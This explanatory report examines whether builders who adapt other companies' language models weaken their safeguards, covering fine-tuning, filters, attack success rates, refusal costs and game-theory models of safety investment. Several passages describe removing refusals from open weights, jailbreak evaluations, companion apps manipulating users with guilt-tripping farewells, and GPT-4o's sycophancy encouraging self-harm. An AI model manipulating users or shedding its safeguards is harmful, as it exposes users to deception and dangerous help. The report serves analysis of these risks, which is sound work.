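# Do economic pressures on AI application builders erode the safety of the models they build on?

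## How applications are built on other companies' models

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous amount of text to write replies to text. Few companies can afford to train a good one, since developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Most businesses that sell an AI product therefore run it on a model that another company trained. The provider is the company that trains the model and releases it or sells access to it, and the builder is the company that makes an application with it. Providers try to stop their models from helping with harmful requests, and builders adapt those models to their own line of business. The concern is that this adaptation undoes some of the protection, and that builders have commercial reasons to let this happen.

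### From the provider to the customer

Suppose a shop with nine employees sells garden machinery online and wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions. The shop opens an account with a model provider, or with a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google that hosts the provider's model. Its one programmer writes instructions for the model to answer only questions about the shop's products, be polite and never promise a refund. These instructions are called the system prompt, and the model reads them before every customer's message. The programmer also connects the shop's manuals so that the software can look up the right page.

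When a customer types that a hedge trimmer will not start, the shop's software combines the message with the system prompt and the manual page on starting the motor. It sends these to the provider through an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. The provider may run a filter on the incoming text before the model writes a reply, and a second filter may check the reply. The shop's software may also run its own checks before showing the answer under the shop's logo.

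Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, trace a customer-service chatbot of this kind. The provider, host, builder and user each manage different components and can typically see only their own. The shop cannot inspect how the provider trained the model, and the provider cannot see what the shop's software does to a reply. There may also be intermediaries between the provider and the builder. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes intermediaries that add prompt-writing guidelines or "safe-mode" settings to a core model, and notes that an application written around one model's quirks can be costly to move to another.

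If a system prompt is not enough, the shop can fine-tune the model, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, say two thousand past exchanges with customers. Some providers sell this through the API. The shop uploads its examples but has no direct access to the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the model writes. A cheap form of fine-tuning, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged; *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) treats the add-on as an additional model. According to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), the builder contributes data and expertise to fine-tuning, while the provider supplies the model and the computing power and earns revenue from both. It cites two firms that fine-tuned OpenAI's models on their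 own legal data.

Instead of using the API, the shop could download an open-weight model, one whose weights are available for anyone to run and alter. It would run the model on its own or rented computers, so its customers' messages would not need to pass through the provider. Open-weight is a looser term than open source, because the developers of such models usually keep the training code and data to themselves, and some, like Meta with its Llama models, attach a restrictive licence.

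### The layers of safeguards

"Safeguards" here means everything used to stop harmful output. The deepest layer is safety training. People rate a model's replies, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they rate well. Developers also write attacks on their own model and train it to resist them. The visible result is that the model refuses some requests. Training stores this behavior in the model's weights, so anything that changes the weights can change it.

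The provider runs filters around the model. These are separate programs, called classifiers, that sort text into safe and unsafe, and OpenAI says they have long been a primary layer of its defences. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they work well against accidental harm and much misuse, but they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them. Somebody pays for that computing power on every message. Providers also monitor use and can close the account of a customer who misuses the model. The builder may add its own filters, or a narrow system prompt that keeps the chatbot on one topic, such as hedge trimmers. The last safeguard is the terms of use, which work by contract.

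None of these layers is reliable alone. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, compare them to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. In the tests they cite, sophisticated attackers given ten attempts got past a model's safeguards about half the time.

### What a builder can change

How many slices a builder can remove depends on the kind of access it has.

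| Layer | With paid API access | With downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Stays as shipped, unless the provider offers fine-tuning | The builder can train or edit it away |
| Provider's filters | The builder can adjust some, within the provider's limits | Absent, unless the builder installs a substitute |
| Provider's monitoring | Stays, and the provider can cut off access | None |
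| Builder's own filters and system prompt | The builder decides | The builder decides |
| Terms of use | The provider can enforce them by closing the account | A licence may apply, but the provider cannot watch for breaches |

The limits in the middle column vary a good deal. Google's *Safety settings*, the documentation for builders who use its Gemini models, lists five adjustable filters, including ones for hate speech and dangerous content. For Gemini 2.5 and later models, all five are off by default because Google relies on the model's own training for most uses. Builders can't turn off protections against a few core harms, such as content that endangers children. Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, which covers the classic version of its Foundry service, describes filters that by default block violent, hateful, sexual and self-harm content of medium or high severity. Any customer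 can set these filters to block only high-severity content, but switching them off requires Microsoft's approval. Customers don't need approval to switch off the separate filter for jailbreaks, which are prompts that users write to get around safeguards.

A missing filter is therefore weak evidence that a builder removed it. A shop that runs its chatbot on a current Gemini model without changing the default settings has none of the five filters.

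System prompts also have limits. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company wants its models to prioritize OpenAI's instructions over the builder's, and the builder's over the user's. Builders cannot override OpenAI's hard rules, but they may change the rest, which are defaults such as tone. OpenAI trains its models to follow this ranking but concedes that they do not yet do so perfectly.

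Fine-tuning through an API goes further because it alters the weights that produce the model's refusals. OpenAI is phasing out its self-serve fine-tuning service. Under its timetable, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start after 7 May 2026, and existing customers will not be able to create new jobs from 6 January 2027. The invented shop, as a new customer, would have to use another provider or an open-weight model. Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning, and its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* places the service between ordinary API access and the release of weights, because the customer can change the model but the provider can still monitor its use, keep guardrails around it and revoke access.

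A provider loses those powers once it releases a model's weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that users can trivially disable any filter shipped with the model, and that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. The provider also cannot take back a release. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. It could not do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

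A builder who downloads a model's weights can also end up with fewer safeguards than the API provides, without removing any. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* warns that some developers will have to add safeguards to match the protections built into the API. These builders have to find a classifier, run it on every message and pay for it, and a business short of money or staff may not get round to it.

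### Estimating the safety margin

A product becomes less safe when its safety margin shrinks, meaning that it withstands less harmful use before it causes harm. Researchers can't observe this margin directly, so they estimate it by giving the system a list of harmful requests and having a person or a judge model (a model that scores another model's answers) decide which answers are harmful. A lower share of requests that get a harmful answer indicates a wider margin. When the requests include a trick for getting past safeguards, this share is usually called the attack success rate.

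To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the provider's model answers 3 of 100 harmful requests before the shop fine-tunes it on customer emails, and 20 afterward. If a filter then stops half of those 20 answers, 10 reach a user. In general, if the model answers *m* of 100 harmful requests and the filter stops a fraction *f* of the answers, *m* × (1 − *f*) answers get through.

The fine-tuning changed the model in the same way in all four of the following cases, but how much safety the shop lost depends on whether there was a filter before and after. With no filter at either time, harmful answers rise from 3 to 20. With the same filter at both times, they rise from 1.5 to 10. If the shop had no filter before and added one when it fine-tuned, they rise from 3 to 10. If it switched from a filtered API to a downloaded copy with no filter, they rise from 1.5 to 20, about thirteenfold.

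The calculation also assumes that the filter stops half of the harmful requests that reach it. A real filter might catch nearly all the blatant requests that the fine-tuned model has begun to answer, or miss most of them, and only a test of the whole product would show which. With 100 requests, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 1 to 8.5 for a count of 3 and roughly 5.5 to 17 for a count of 10, so a test of this size could easily misjudge the smaller losses. The share also doesn't reflect how often people make such requests, and requests for help with malware are rare at a hedge-trimmer shop.

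The measured attack success rate also depends on who judges the answers. In *What Counts as Attack Success*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated evaluators on the same answers from two of Meta's Llama models under one kind of attack. The rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the model and the evaluator, while a human annotator put it at 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. One evaluator rated the first model as weaker and another rated the second as weaker, partly because the latter evaluator flagged refusals that merely mentioned bombs. The cutoff mattered too. On a five-point scale of harm, the rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as successes and 1.3% when only the top score did.

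Evaluators agreed more about large differences. When the researchers compared that attack with one that strips refusals out of the model, all eight evaluators found the second far more effective, though their estimates of the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. A reported jump from 3% to 20% is therefore more reliable than one from 3% to 5%, but it may still be inaccurate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which checked judge models against 6,442 human-verified samples, warns that judges validated on one set of answers can fail on answers from other models and attacks, and that their errors can inflate success rates. Fine-tuning changes how a model writes, so a judge that did well on the underlying model's answers may do worse on the customised model's.

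### Three links from money to harm

Economic pressure erodes the safety of applications only if builders face commercial pressure that bears on safeguards, that pressure changes what they do, and the change makes the product less safe.

Suppose the shop's chatbot refuses to explain how to sharpen a hedge trimmer's blades because the request resembles one about weapons. Customers give up and buy elsewhere, which puts economic pressure on the shop. The shop responds by fine-tuning the model on examples of cheerful, compliant answers, and the chatbot then also answers requests it should refuse. This could have been avoided if customers had not cared about the refusal, if the shop had instead fixed the problem with one sentence in the system prompt, or if a filter had caught the fine-tuned model's unsafe answers. The shop can make its chatbot less safe without deciding to, as a side effect of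 a change meant to increase sales.

Laboratory studies mostly test the third link. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) summarises a well-known study in which researchers fine-tuned two models and found that even harmless datasets weakened their refusals to some extent. The researchers chose the data and were not selling a product, so their result shows that a customer could damage a model's safeguards by accident, but not how many customers have or why they fine-tuned. The result also concerns the model more than the product built on it. Neumann and Singh observe that most audits examine either the model in isolation or the finished application as a black box, and so miss how the components in between affect one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses.

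The first two links need different evidence: how many sales a builder lost because of refusals, which settings it chose, and what it did when a cheaper or more permissive option appeared. Economic theory can substitute for some of this evidence. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a game in which a provider and a builder each invest in a product's performance and safety to maximise their share of the revenue minus their costs. Because the economic pressure is assumed and the builder's conduct is derived from it mathematically, the result describes what a profit-maximising builder would do, but not whether a given builder behaves this way.

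The test also excludes much evidence that looks relevant. A company that trains its own model and rushes to release it with weak safeguards may well be responding to competition, but it is acting as a provider, so its conduct is not evidence about builders. The test excludes the flattering GPT-4o update for this reason, since OpenAI both caused and fixed the fault in its own model. A company that downloads someone else's open-weight model and trains it further counts as a builder, however much training it does, because the safeguards it may weaken were another company's work.

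## What builders gain and lose by relaxing safeguards

### Customers who leave after a refusal

The most obvious commercial reason to loosen a safeguard is that refusals annoy customers, who may then leave. It is difficult to count how many leave for this reason. A builder could turn off refusals for half its customers and compare the two groups, but it would then be deliberately answering risky requests, and builders that use a model through an API usually can't turn its refusals off. Comparing customers who were refused with everyone else is misleading, because people who ask risky questions tend to leave early even when they aren't refused.

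Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used the randomness in how a language model picks its words to estimate whether a refusal makes users less likely to write again. The same model can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. Kireyev took two public collections of chatbot conversations, found near-identical risky prompts that had been refused in some conversations and answered in others, and compared how often users wrote again after the first reply. The collections cover 15 models, some with two groups of users, and 13 of these combinations of model and user group had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal lowered the share of users who wrote again by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

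When Koala-13b, an early open chatbot, refused a request, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue than users who weren't refused, but the gap shrank to about 3 points once Kireyev adjusted for differences between the groups. The effect also depends on the users. Refusals by GPT-4o reduced the likelihood of continuing by 7.6 points among general users and by 2.9 points in a sample weighted toward risky prompts. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, the estimate suggested that refused users were more likely to continue, because many stayed to retry the request, though the margin of error was wide.

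If a chatbot refuses something in 5 of every 100 conversations, a loss of 3 to 17 points per refusal means that refusals end between 0.15 and 0.85 of those 100 conversations early. That is a small loss for most businesses, and the estimate may not apply to them. Kireyev warns against applying the figures to consumer products, since both collections came from research-type sites that attracted enthusiasts and testers. The figures also measure whether users sent one more message, not whether they cancelled a subscription. Some of the refusals were justified, so the share of the loss caused by over-refusal is unknown.

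The penalty for refusing is larger in user votes. Kireyev cites an analysis of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers. In that analysis, refusing on ethical grounds cut a model's win rate from 36% to 8%. The result may not carry over to apps, because their customers rarely see a second answer to compare.

A builder can also make users less dissatisfied with a refusal by explaining it, without relaxing the safeguard. In the experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), adding an explanation to occasional refusals raised people's satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. Even with explanations, average satisfaction was slightly lower than among people who received no refusals.

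### The complaints about Fable 5

Customers can also press the provider to relax its safeguards, as they did after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Classifiers intercepted requests about sensitive parts of cybersecurity and biology and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned these safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, but triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

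A builder in a heavily filtered field would have fared much worse than that average. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. An app for biology students would have triggered the filter constantly, while the garden-machinery shop might never have noticed it.

Many customers complained that Claude Fable 5 would not help with entirely benign requests (Wright, 2026, *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*). Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". But most of the anger that Goldman (2026) described in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* was about a different safeguard, which secretly weakened the model's help with advanced AI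 research. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic, apologised, and promised to make the safeguard visible. In a statement that Willison (2026) reposted, Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and produce fewer false alarms.

Anthropic then loosened the filters. By August it had cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% in its own tests. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of the next version, promised that the cybersecurity filters would intervene about 60% less often in an average session of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Part of that 60% comes from a policy change that allows the new version to search for software vulnerabilities, so the figure does not measure the filters' accuracy alone.

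A builder who waited two months therefore got some relief without relaxing any safeguards. Others could switch to a different model. Wright describes a start-up, Abliteration, that sells a model with its refusals removed and seems to be trying to attract developers annoyed by Anthropic's filters. We can't tell from the complaints how many builders switched.

### Demand for roleplay and sexual content

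Some customers want things that a cautious provider restricts. The largest public source of evidence on this is OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one service. In *State of AI* (2025), Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, who work at OpenRouter and the venture-capital firm a16z, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) of its traffic, mostly from the 13 months to November 2025. They knew which model handled each request, how long the request was and what it cost, but they could not read it. To identify topics, they relied on an automatic classifier that OpenRouter had run on about 0.25% of prompts since May 2025, using at most the first 1,000 characters of each.

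Roleplay, in which the model plays a character in a story, a game or a relationship, accounted for about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models processed. Programming accounted for roughly 15–20%.

Most of this roleplay is not evidence of harmful use. Across all models on the marketplace, the classifier labeled nearly 60% of roleplay tokens as roleplaying games and 15.4% as adult content. If open-weight models had the same mix, adult roleplay would make up about 8% of their tokens. The true share could be higher, since a story can turn sexual after its first 1,000 characters. Sexual fiction can also be legal and harmless, even where a provider's terms forbid it.

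Roleplay moved toward open-weight models in 2025, as proprietary models' share of it fell from about 70% in May to 42% late in the year. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open models appeal to roleplayers partly because content filters constrain them less. That is plausible, but roleplay is also one of the cheaper uses on the marketplace, so builders may have moved to save money, and the data cannot separate the two motives.

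OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate that it handles just under 1% of all language model use. In a post announcing the OpenRouter study, Aubakirova and Midha (2025) reported that the marketplace handled more than one trillion tokens a day, compared with about 8.6 trillion for OpenAI's API alone. OpenRouter's records exclude companies that buy directly from a provider and people who run models on their own computers, some of whom may do so for privacy.

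Open-weight models' share of usage there has since grown. They produced 69.1% of the tokens in a later snapshot described in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, and Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* put Chinese open models alone at more than half of usage by June 2026. These figures cover all uses, including programming, and the 2025 estimate appears to be the latest for roleplay specifically.

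### The reward for keeping people engaged

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they profit when people keep coming back. Chai Research, which runs one of these apps, measured how much it could gain by choosing replies for engagement. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues started with a version of GPT-J, a small open-weight model from another group, that was fine-tuned on novels. They trained a second model on records of past chats to predict which replies users would like. The chatbot then wrote four candidate replies to each message and showed the user the one that the second model scored highest.

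They tried three definitions of a good reply and followed new users for 30 days. Compared with the plain chatbot, choosing replies that kept the conversation going raised the number of users still active on day 30 by 12.1%. Choosing replies that users did not ask the chatbot to rewrite raised it by 24.7%, and combining both raised it by 30.3%. For every 100 users the plain chatbot would have kept, the combined version kept about 130. In other tests, conversations grew by up to 70%.

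Training for continuation alone lengthened conversations by 23.6%. Training against rewrites lengthened them by only 3.6% but kept more users. A builder who wants loyal customers may therefore do better by avoiding bad replies than by prolonging every chat. The experiment did not measure harm, and GPT-J, which dates from 2021, came without the safety training of later chatbots, so there was little safety to erode. The results are evidence of the commercial reward for engagement, but not of its effect on safety.

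A more recent experiment also found that more users returned while time in conversation stayed the same. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) compared a retrained chatbot with the existing one on a live service, with about 6,700 users in each group. The share of users who returned within a week was 2.6 percentage points higher with the retrained chatbot. Simulated conversations showed more appreciation from users and no measurable change in distress.

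Other companion apps keep users talking in ways that look worse. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play a user who chatted briefly with companion apps and then said goodbye. Across 1,200 farewells on the most-downloaded apps, 37% of the replies used a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, and the people who stayed did so more out of anger or curiosity than enjoyment. Because the audit recorded only what the apps wrote, it is unclear whether the companies had asked for these replies or just failed to prevent them.

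The costs to users may take longer to appear. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being through reduced contact with other people. But people who were becoming lonelier may also have turned to the app more, and most of the original group did not return for the second survey. In *Frictionless Love* (2026), users reported comfort and intimacy as well as distraction, stress and patterns resembling addiction. Safeguards against such harm can directly reduce engagement. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of companion apps, cites research in which distress deepened when a reply mirrored a person's mood instead of challenging it, yet users may well prefer replies that mirror their mood.

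### The cost of models, filters and tests

Builders rarely publish their profit margins, but we can estimate what a safeguard adds to their bills. Suppose each message to the garden shop's chatbot sends the model 3,000 tokens, mostly the system prompt and a manual page, and gets 300 back. At Fable 5.1's list prices of $10 per million tokens in and $50 per million out, each message costs 4.5 cents, or $450 for 10,000 messages. DeepSeek V3, an older and weaker open-weight model, averaged about 39 cents per million tokens on OpenRouter in 2025. At that price, the same 10,000 messages would cost about $13.

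Adding a safety filter would also raise a builder's costs. Kireyev paid about $0.30 to have a small model check 1,000 replies for refusals, using a discounted service that returns its results later. A safety filter has to work immediately and could cost more, but at the same price it would add $3 to either shop's bill. That is less than 1% for the shop on the expensive model and almost a quarter for the shop on the cheap one. The amount is small for either shop, but a companion app that handles 100 million messages a month would pay $30,000 a month at that price.

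Slower replies can also reduce engagement. When Irvine and colleagues artificially delayed Chai's replies by one second, conversations became about 3% shorter, and a two-second delay shortened them by about 6%. A filter that delayed every reply by a second could therefore reduce a companion app's engagement even if it never blocked anything.

For a small builder, the labour of testing is probably a bigger obstacle than the computing. Telling a harmful-answer rate of 3% from one of 5% takes about 1,500 test requests per version at the usual statistical standards, so comparing the chatbot before and after a change means judging 3,000 answers. A judge model could do this for about a dollar, with the errors described earlier. At a minute per answer, the shop's only programmer would need 50 hours.

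It is less certain how strongly such costs influence builders. In the OpenRouter study, a model that was 10% cheaper had only about 0.5–0.7% more usage, but this comparison between models hides the effect of price because expensive models are often better. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimated that a 10% price cut would raise usage by slightly more than 10% in the short run. Both estimates concern how much builders use a model, so neither directly measures whether they economise on safeguards.

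### Pressures to keep safeguards

Other pressures, including concern for reputation, push builders toward caution. In their last experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells made people more inclined to abandon the app and speak badly of it, and more likely to think the company legally liable. Needy or coercive messages had the strongest effects. The experiment measured stated intentions rather than actual cancellations, but the results suggest that a company tracking only the length of its chats would overlook some of the harm these messages do to its business. Builders also risk lawsuits, and the paper mentions legal disputes involving Character.ai and Chai.

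Tightening a safeguard can also upset customers. When the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay, some users described something like grief. A builder may find it harder to restrict a permissive product than to sell a strict one from the start.

Evidence from Anthropic's customers is mixed on the common claim that business buyers favour safety. A hospital or bank may well ask for test results before it signs a contract. But the monitoring system that Anthropic developed with more than 100 customers, in industries such as finance and healthcare, answers a demand for privacy. It lets customers keep their data on cloud storage they control, with their own staff doing any human review by default, while Anthropic can still detect misuse. The feedback on safeguards that Anthropic addressed in Fable 5.1 was about harmless requests that its filters had blocked. These buyers negotiated over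 safeguards, but they were not plainly asking for stricter ones.

App stores can refuse to carry a product. Apple's guidelines prohibit overtly sexual or pornographic material, and since 2024 Google Play has required apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output. A builder can avoid both stores by selling through a website, but it still has to take payments. In July 2025 the online game shops Steam and Itch.io removed or hid many adult titles under pressure from payment companies. A companion app that takes card payments depends on the same kind of company. This pressure falls mainly on sexual content, so it gives the builder of a coding assistant little reason to make it better at refusing requests for malware.

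Insurers can make a builder bear more of its own risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. An insurer that adopts them does not have to pay for certain injuries or losses that a chatbot causes. Other insurers see a business opportunity in these risks. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, certifies AI agents against its own standard and links insurance to the result. A builder gains from certification only if it wants the insurance or a customer demands certification, and a very small business may go without either.

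Some limits remain even at the permissive end of the market. Abliteration, which advertises a model that does not refuse, told Wright that its models will not describe child sexual abuse or self-harm.

### How builders weigh the two sides

Researchers appear to have rarely surveyed or interviewed builders about how they make these choices. Most of the evidence concerns what customers do or what a company could gain, so any account of builders' own reasoning is a guess.

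Suppose refusals cost the garden shop two sales a month, worth $60 in profit, and one dangerous answer that reached the newspapers would cost it $30,000. Loosening the chatbot pays only if it adds less than a 0.2% chance of such an incident each month, or about one incident every 40 years. The shop does not know the real figures. It hears complaints from customers the chatbot turned away, but the incident has not happened and may never happen, so a busy owner could easily give the complaints too much weight.

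One more sentence in the system prompt would probably recover both sales for this shop at no risk. A companion app has no such simple fix if its customers pay for the content its provider restricts. It stands to gain much more by relaxing safeguards, and its users may also have more to lose.

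## What economic models predict about safety investment

Theorists have little evidence on how real builders decide, so they assume that builders maximise profit. They usually model the decisions as a game, which sets out the players, the order in which they act, their choices and the resulting payoffs. Solving the game means finding an equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only its own choice. Two such games describe a provider and the builders that adapt its model. They lead to different conclusions about whether a weak safety rule for builders can do harm. In both, a builder can add safety to the model but cannot remove any.

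### The fine-tuning game

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) treats the provider and the builder as partners who first agree on how to split revenue. The provider then pays to bring the model to some level of performance, and the builder pays to improve it further for its own line of business. Each earns its share of the revenue minus its own costs. Even a party with all the bargaining power may offer the other a share, because the other will then invest more, increasing the revenue they split. Laufer and colleagues give the example of Apple, which lets outside developers write iPhone apps and shares the income with them.

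When one provider serves many builders, some builders improve the model before selling it (contributors), some sell it unchanged (free-riders), and some stay out of the market (abstainers). For example, a business that only adds its logo to the model would be a free-rider.

In their 2025 paper on weak regulation, Laufer and colleagues added safety to the game, along with a regulator who can set a floor, meaning a minimum level of safety, for either party. In the simplest version, safety is the only thing the two parties invest in. Their payoffs are:

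- Provider: δ · *r* · *s*₁ − *c*₀ · *s*₀²
- Builder: (1 − δ) · *r* · *s*₁ − *c*₁ · (*s*₁ − *s*₀)²

Here *s*₀ is the model's safety after the provider's work, and *s*₁ is the safety of the finished product. Each unit of final safety brings in revenue *r* because customers pay more for a safer product, and the provider receives a share δ of that revenue. *c*₀ and *c*₁ set how expensive safety work is for each party, and the squares make each further unit cost more than the last.

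The builder moves last, so the solution starts there. One more unit of safety brings the builder (1 − δ) · *r* and costs it 2*c*₁ · (*s*₁ − *s*₀). It stops when the two are equal:

*s*₁ = *s*₀ + (1 − δ) · *r* / (2*c*₁)

The amount the builder adds does not depend on how much safety it received. The provider can foresee this. It knows that each unit it adds will raise the finished product's safety by one unit, which earns it δ · *r* and costs it 2*c*₀ · *s*₀. It therefore stops at:

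*s*₀ = δ · *r* / (2*c*₀)

Suppose *r* is 2, both cost numbers are 1, and the parties split the revenue evenly, so δ is 0.5. (In the paper they bargain over δ, but a fixed split keeps the arithmetic simple.) Each party adds 0.5 to the product's safety, for a total of 1.0. The product brings in revenue of 2, so each party takes 1, pays 0.25 for its safety work and keeps 0.75.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

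Now suppose the regulator sets a safety floor of 0.9 for the builder alone. The product already stands at 1.0, but the rule lowers its safety to 0.9 because the provider can now stop investing. Without the rule, a builder that received a model with no safety would raise it only to 0.5. The rule requires 0.9, which earns the builder 0.9 and costs it 0.81. The builder complies because a profit of 0.09 is better than nothing. The provider earns 0.9 without investing, more than the 0.75 it earned before.

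In an unregulated market, if the provider had stopped investing, the product's safety would have dropped to 0.5 and the provider's income would have dropped with it.

With the same numbers, other floors give these results:

| Floor | Provider adds | Builder adds | Final safety | Provider's payoff | Builder's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 on the builder | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
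| 0.9 on the builder | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1.2 on the builder | 0.105 | 1.095 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 1 on the provider and 2 on the builder | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A floor of 0.7 changes nothing, because the provider already earns 0.75 and would earn only 0.7 by doing no work. A floor of 1.2 raises safety, since the builder has to reach it. If the provider did nothing, the builder would pay 1.44 to earn 1.2 and would leave the market, so the provider adds 0.105, just enough for the builder to break even. In this example, a floor lowers safety only if it lies between 0.75 and 1.0. The loss is largest just above 0.75, where the product is almost a quarter less safe. If the floor is above 4, the two parties cannot both cover their costs, so there is no product.

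Laufer and colleagues prove that, with quadratic costs like these, some floor below the unregulated level lowers safety whenever both parties get part of the revenue. The range of harmful floors is wider when the provider's share is larger. In the example above, a provider with a fifth of the revenue stops investing only when the floor is between 0.9 and 1.0, while a provider with four-fifths cuts back at any floor from about 0.61 to 1.0. The problem remains when the parties can bargain over their shares. In the paper's example, a floor slightly below the unregulated level leads them to raise the provider's share from 50% to about 88%, and safety still falls.

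The result also holds when the parties invest in performance as well as safety. The researchers solved 49,686 such games by computer and again found backfiring when the floor was just below the unregulated level and fell mainly on the builder. They also varied how much working on one quality raises the cost of the other. When it raised the cost sharply, the unregulated companies in the simulation put all their money into performance, but they would have earned just as much from safety alone, since their only aim was to avoid paying for both.

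### Why the companies might want a rule

In the paper's more hopeful result, shown in the last row of the table, floors for both parties double safety and raise each party's earnings from 0.75 to 1. The parties don't agree to this by themselves, which may seem odd.

Suppose they did agree, and the provider had already added its 1 unit. The builder would then do best by adding only 0.5, which would earn it 1.25 instead of the 1 it would earn by keeping the agreement. The provider would be left with 0.5, less than it earned with no agreement. A provider that expects this won't make the larger investment. Floors for both parties make the agreement binding, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies call for regulation. They prove that, for any revenue split that gives both parties a share, setting both floors slightly above the unregulated levels benefits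 both.

The backfiring result doesn't support the claim that builders erode safety, though, because the provider cuts back on safety work, not the builder. Under the weak rule, the builder increases its safety work from 0.5 to 0.9 units and loses most of its profit.

### Builders that compete for customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider and several competing builders. Its example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Customers in the model do not pay extra for safety. Builders invest in safety training because it makes accidents rarer, and accidents cost them money through fines or a damaged reputation.

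The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to do. Each builder then negotiates a fee for access to the model, decides how much safety training of its own to add, and finally decides how much to sell. To choose its safety training, the builder minimises the sum of its losses from accidents and its spending on training data:

*A* · *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β + λ · *k*

The builder has *k* units of its own safety data, each costing λ, and the provider has *n* units. Tsoy raises *n* to a power ρ between 0 and 1 because general data is less useful for a travel agency than data about travel. If ρ is 0.5, 49 units of the provider's data count as much as 7 units of the builder's. The number *b* reflects how much accidents cost, *A* reflects how strongly higher costs reduce the builder's profit, and β reflects how quickly more data reduces accidents.

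Each further unit of data prevents fewer accidents than the one before. The builder keeps adding data until another unit would cost more than it saves, which happens when the total, *k* + *n*^ρ, reaches a target:

*k*ₘ = (β · *b* · *A* / λ)^(1/(1 + β))

The builder supplies whatever the provider has left undone, or nothing if the provider has already reached the target:

*k* = max(0, *k*ₘ − *n*^ρ)

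If β = 1 and *b* · *A* / λ = 100, the target is √100 = 10. If the provider's work counts for 7, the builder adds 3. If it counts for 12, the builder adds nothing and the total is 12.

If accidents cost the builder only a quarter as much, the target falls by half, from 10 to the square root of 25, or 5. With β = 1, a product at 5 has twice as many accidents as a product at 10. If the provider's work already counts for 7, the total would be 7 rather than 5.

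Tsoy finds that competition generally leads builders to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. For example, a travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. The agency gains from those customers, although the industry as a whole gains much less.

More competitors can still make products less safe. Suppose two builders with moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) have a safety target of 10. The level that would maximise industry profit is then about 8.7. With five builders in the same market, Tsoy's formulas give a target of 8.3 and an industry optimum of 5.4, and with ten builders, a target of 6.7 and an optimum of 3.3. Competition widens the gap between the target and the optimum, but both fall because each builder sells less and earns less from avoiding accidents. Total safety rises again only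 if there are so many builders that the provider, which can charge all of them for a better model, invests past their target.

Industry profit also leaves out any harm to customers or strangers that the companies don't have to pay for, so a builder can invest more in safety than would maximize industry profit and still invest far too little.

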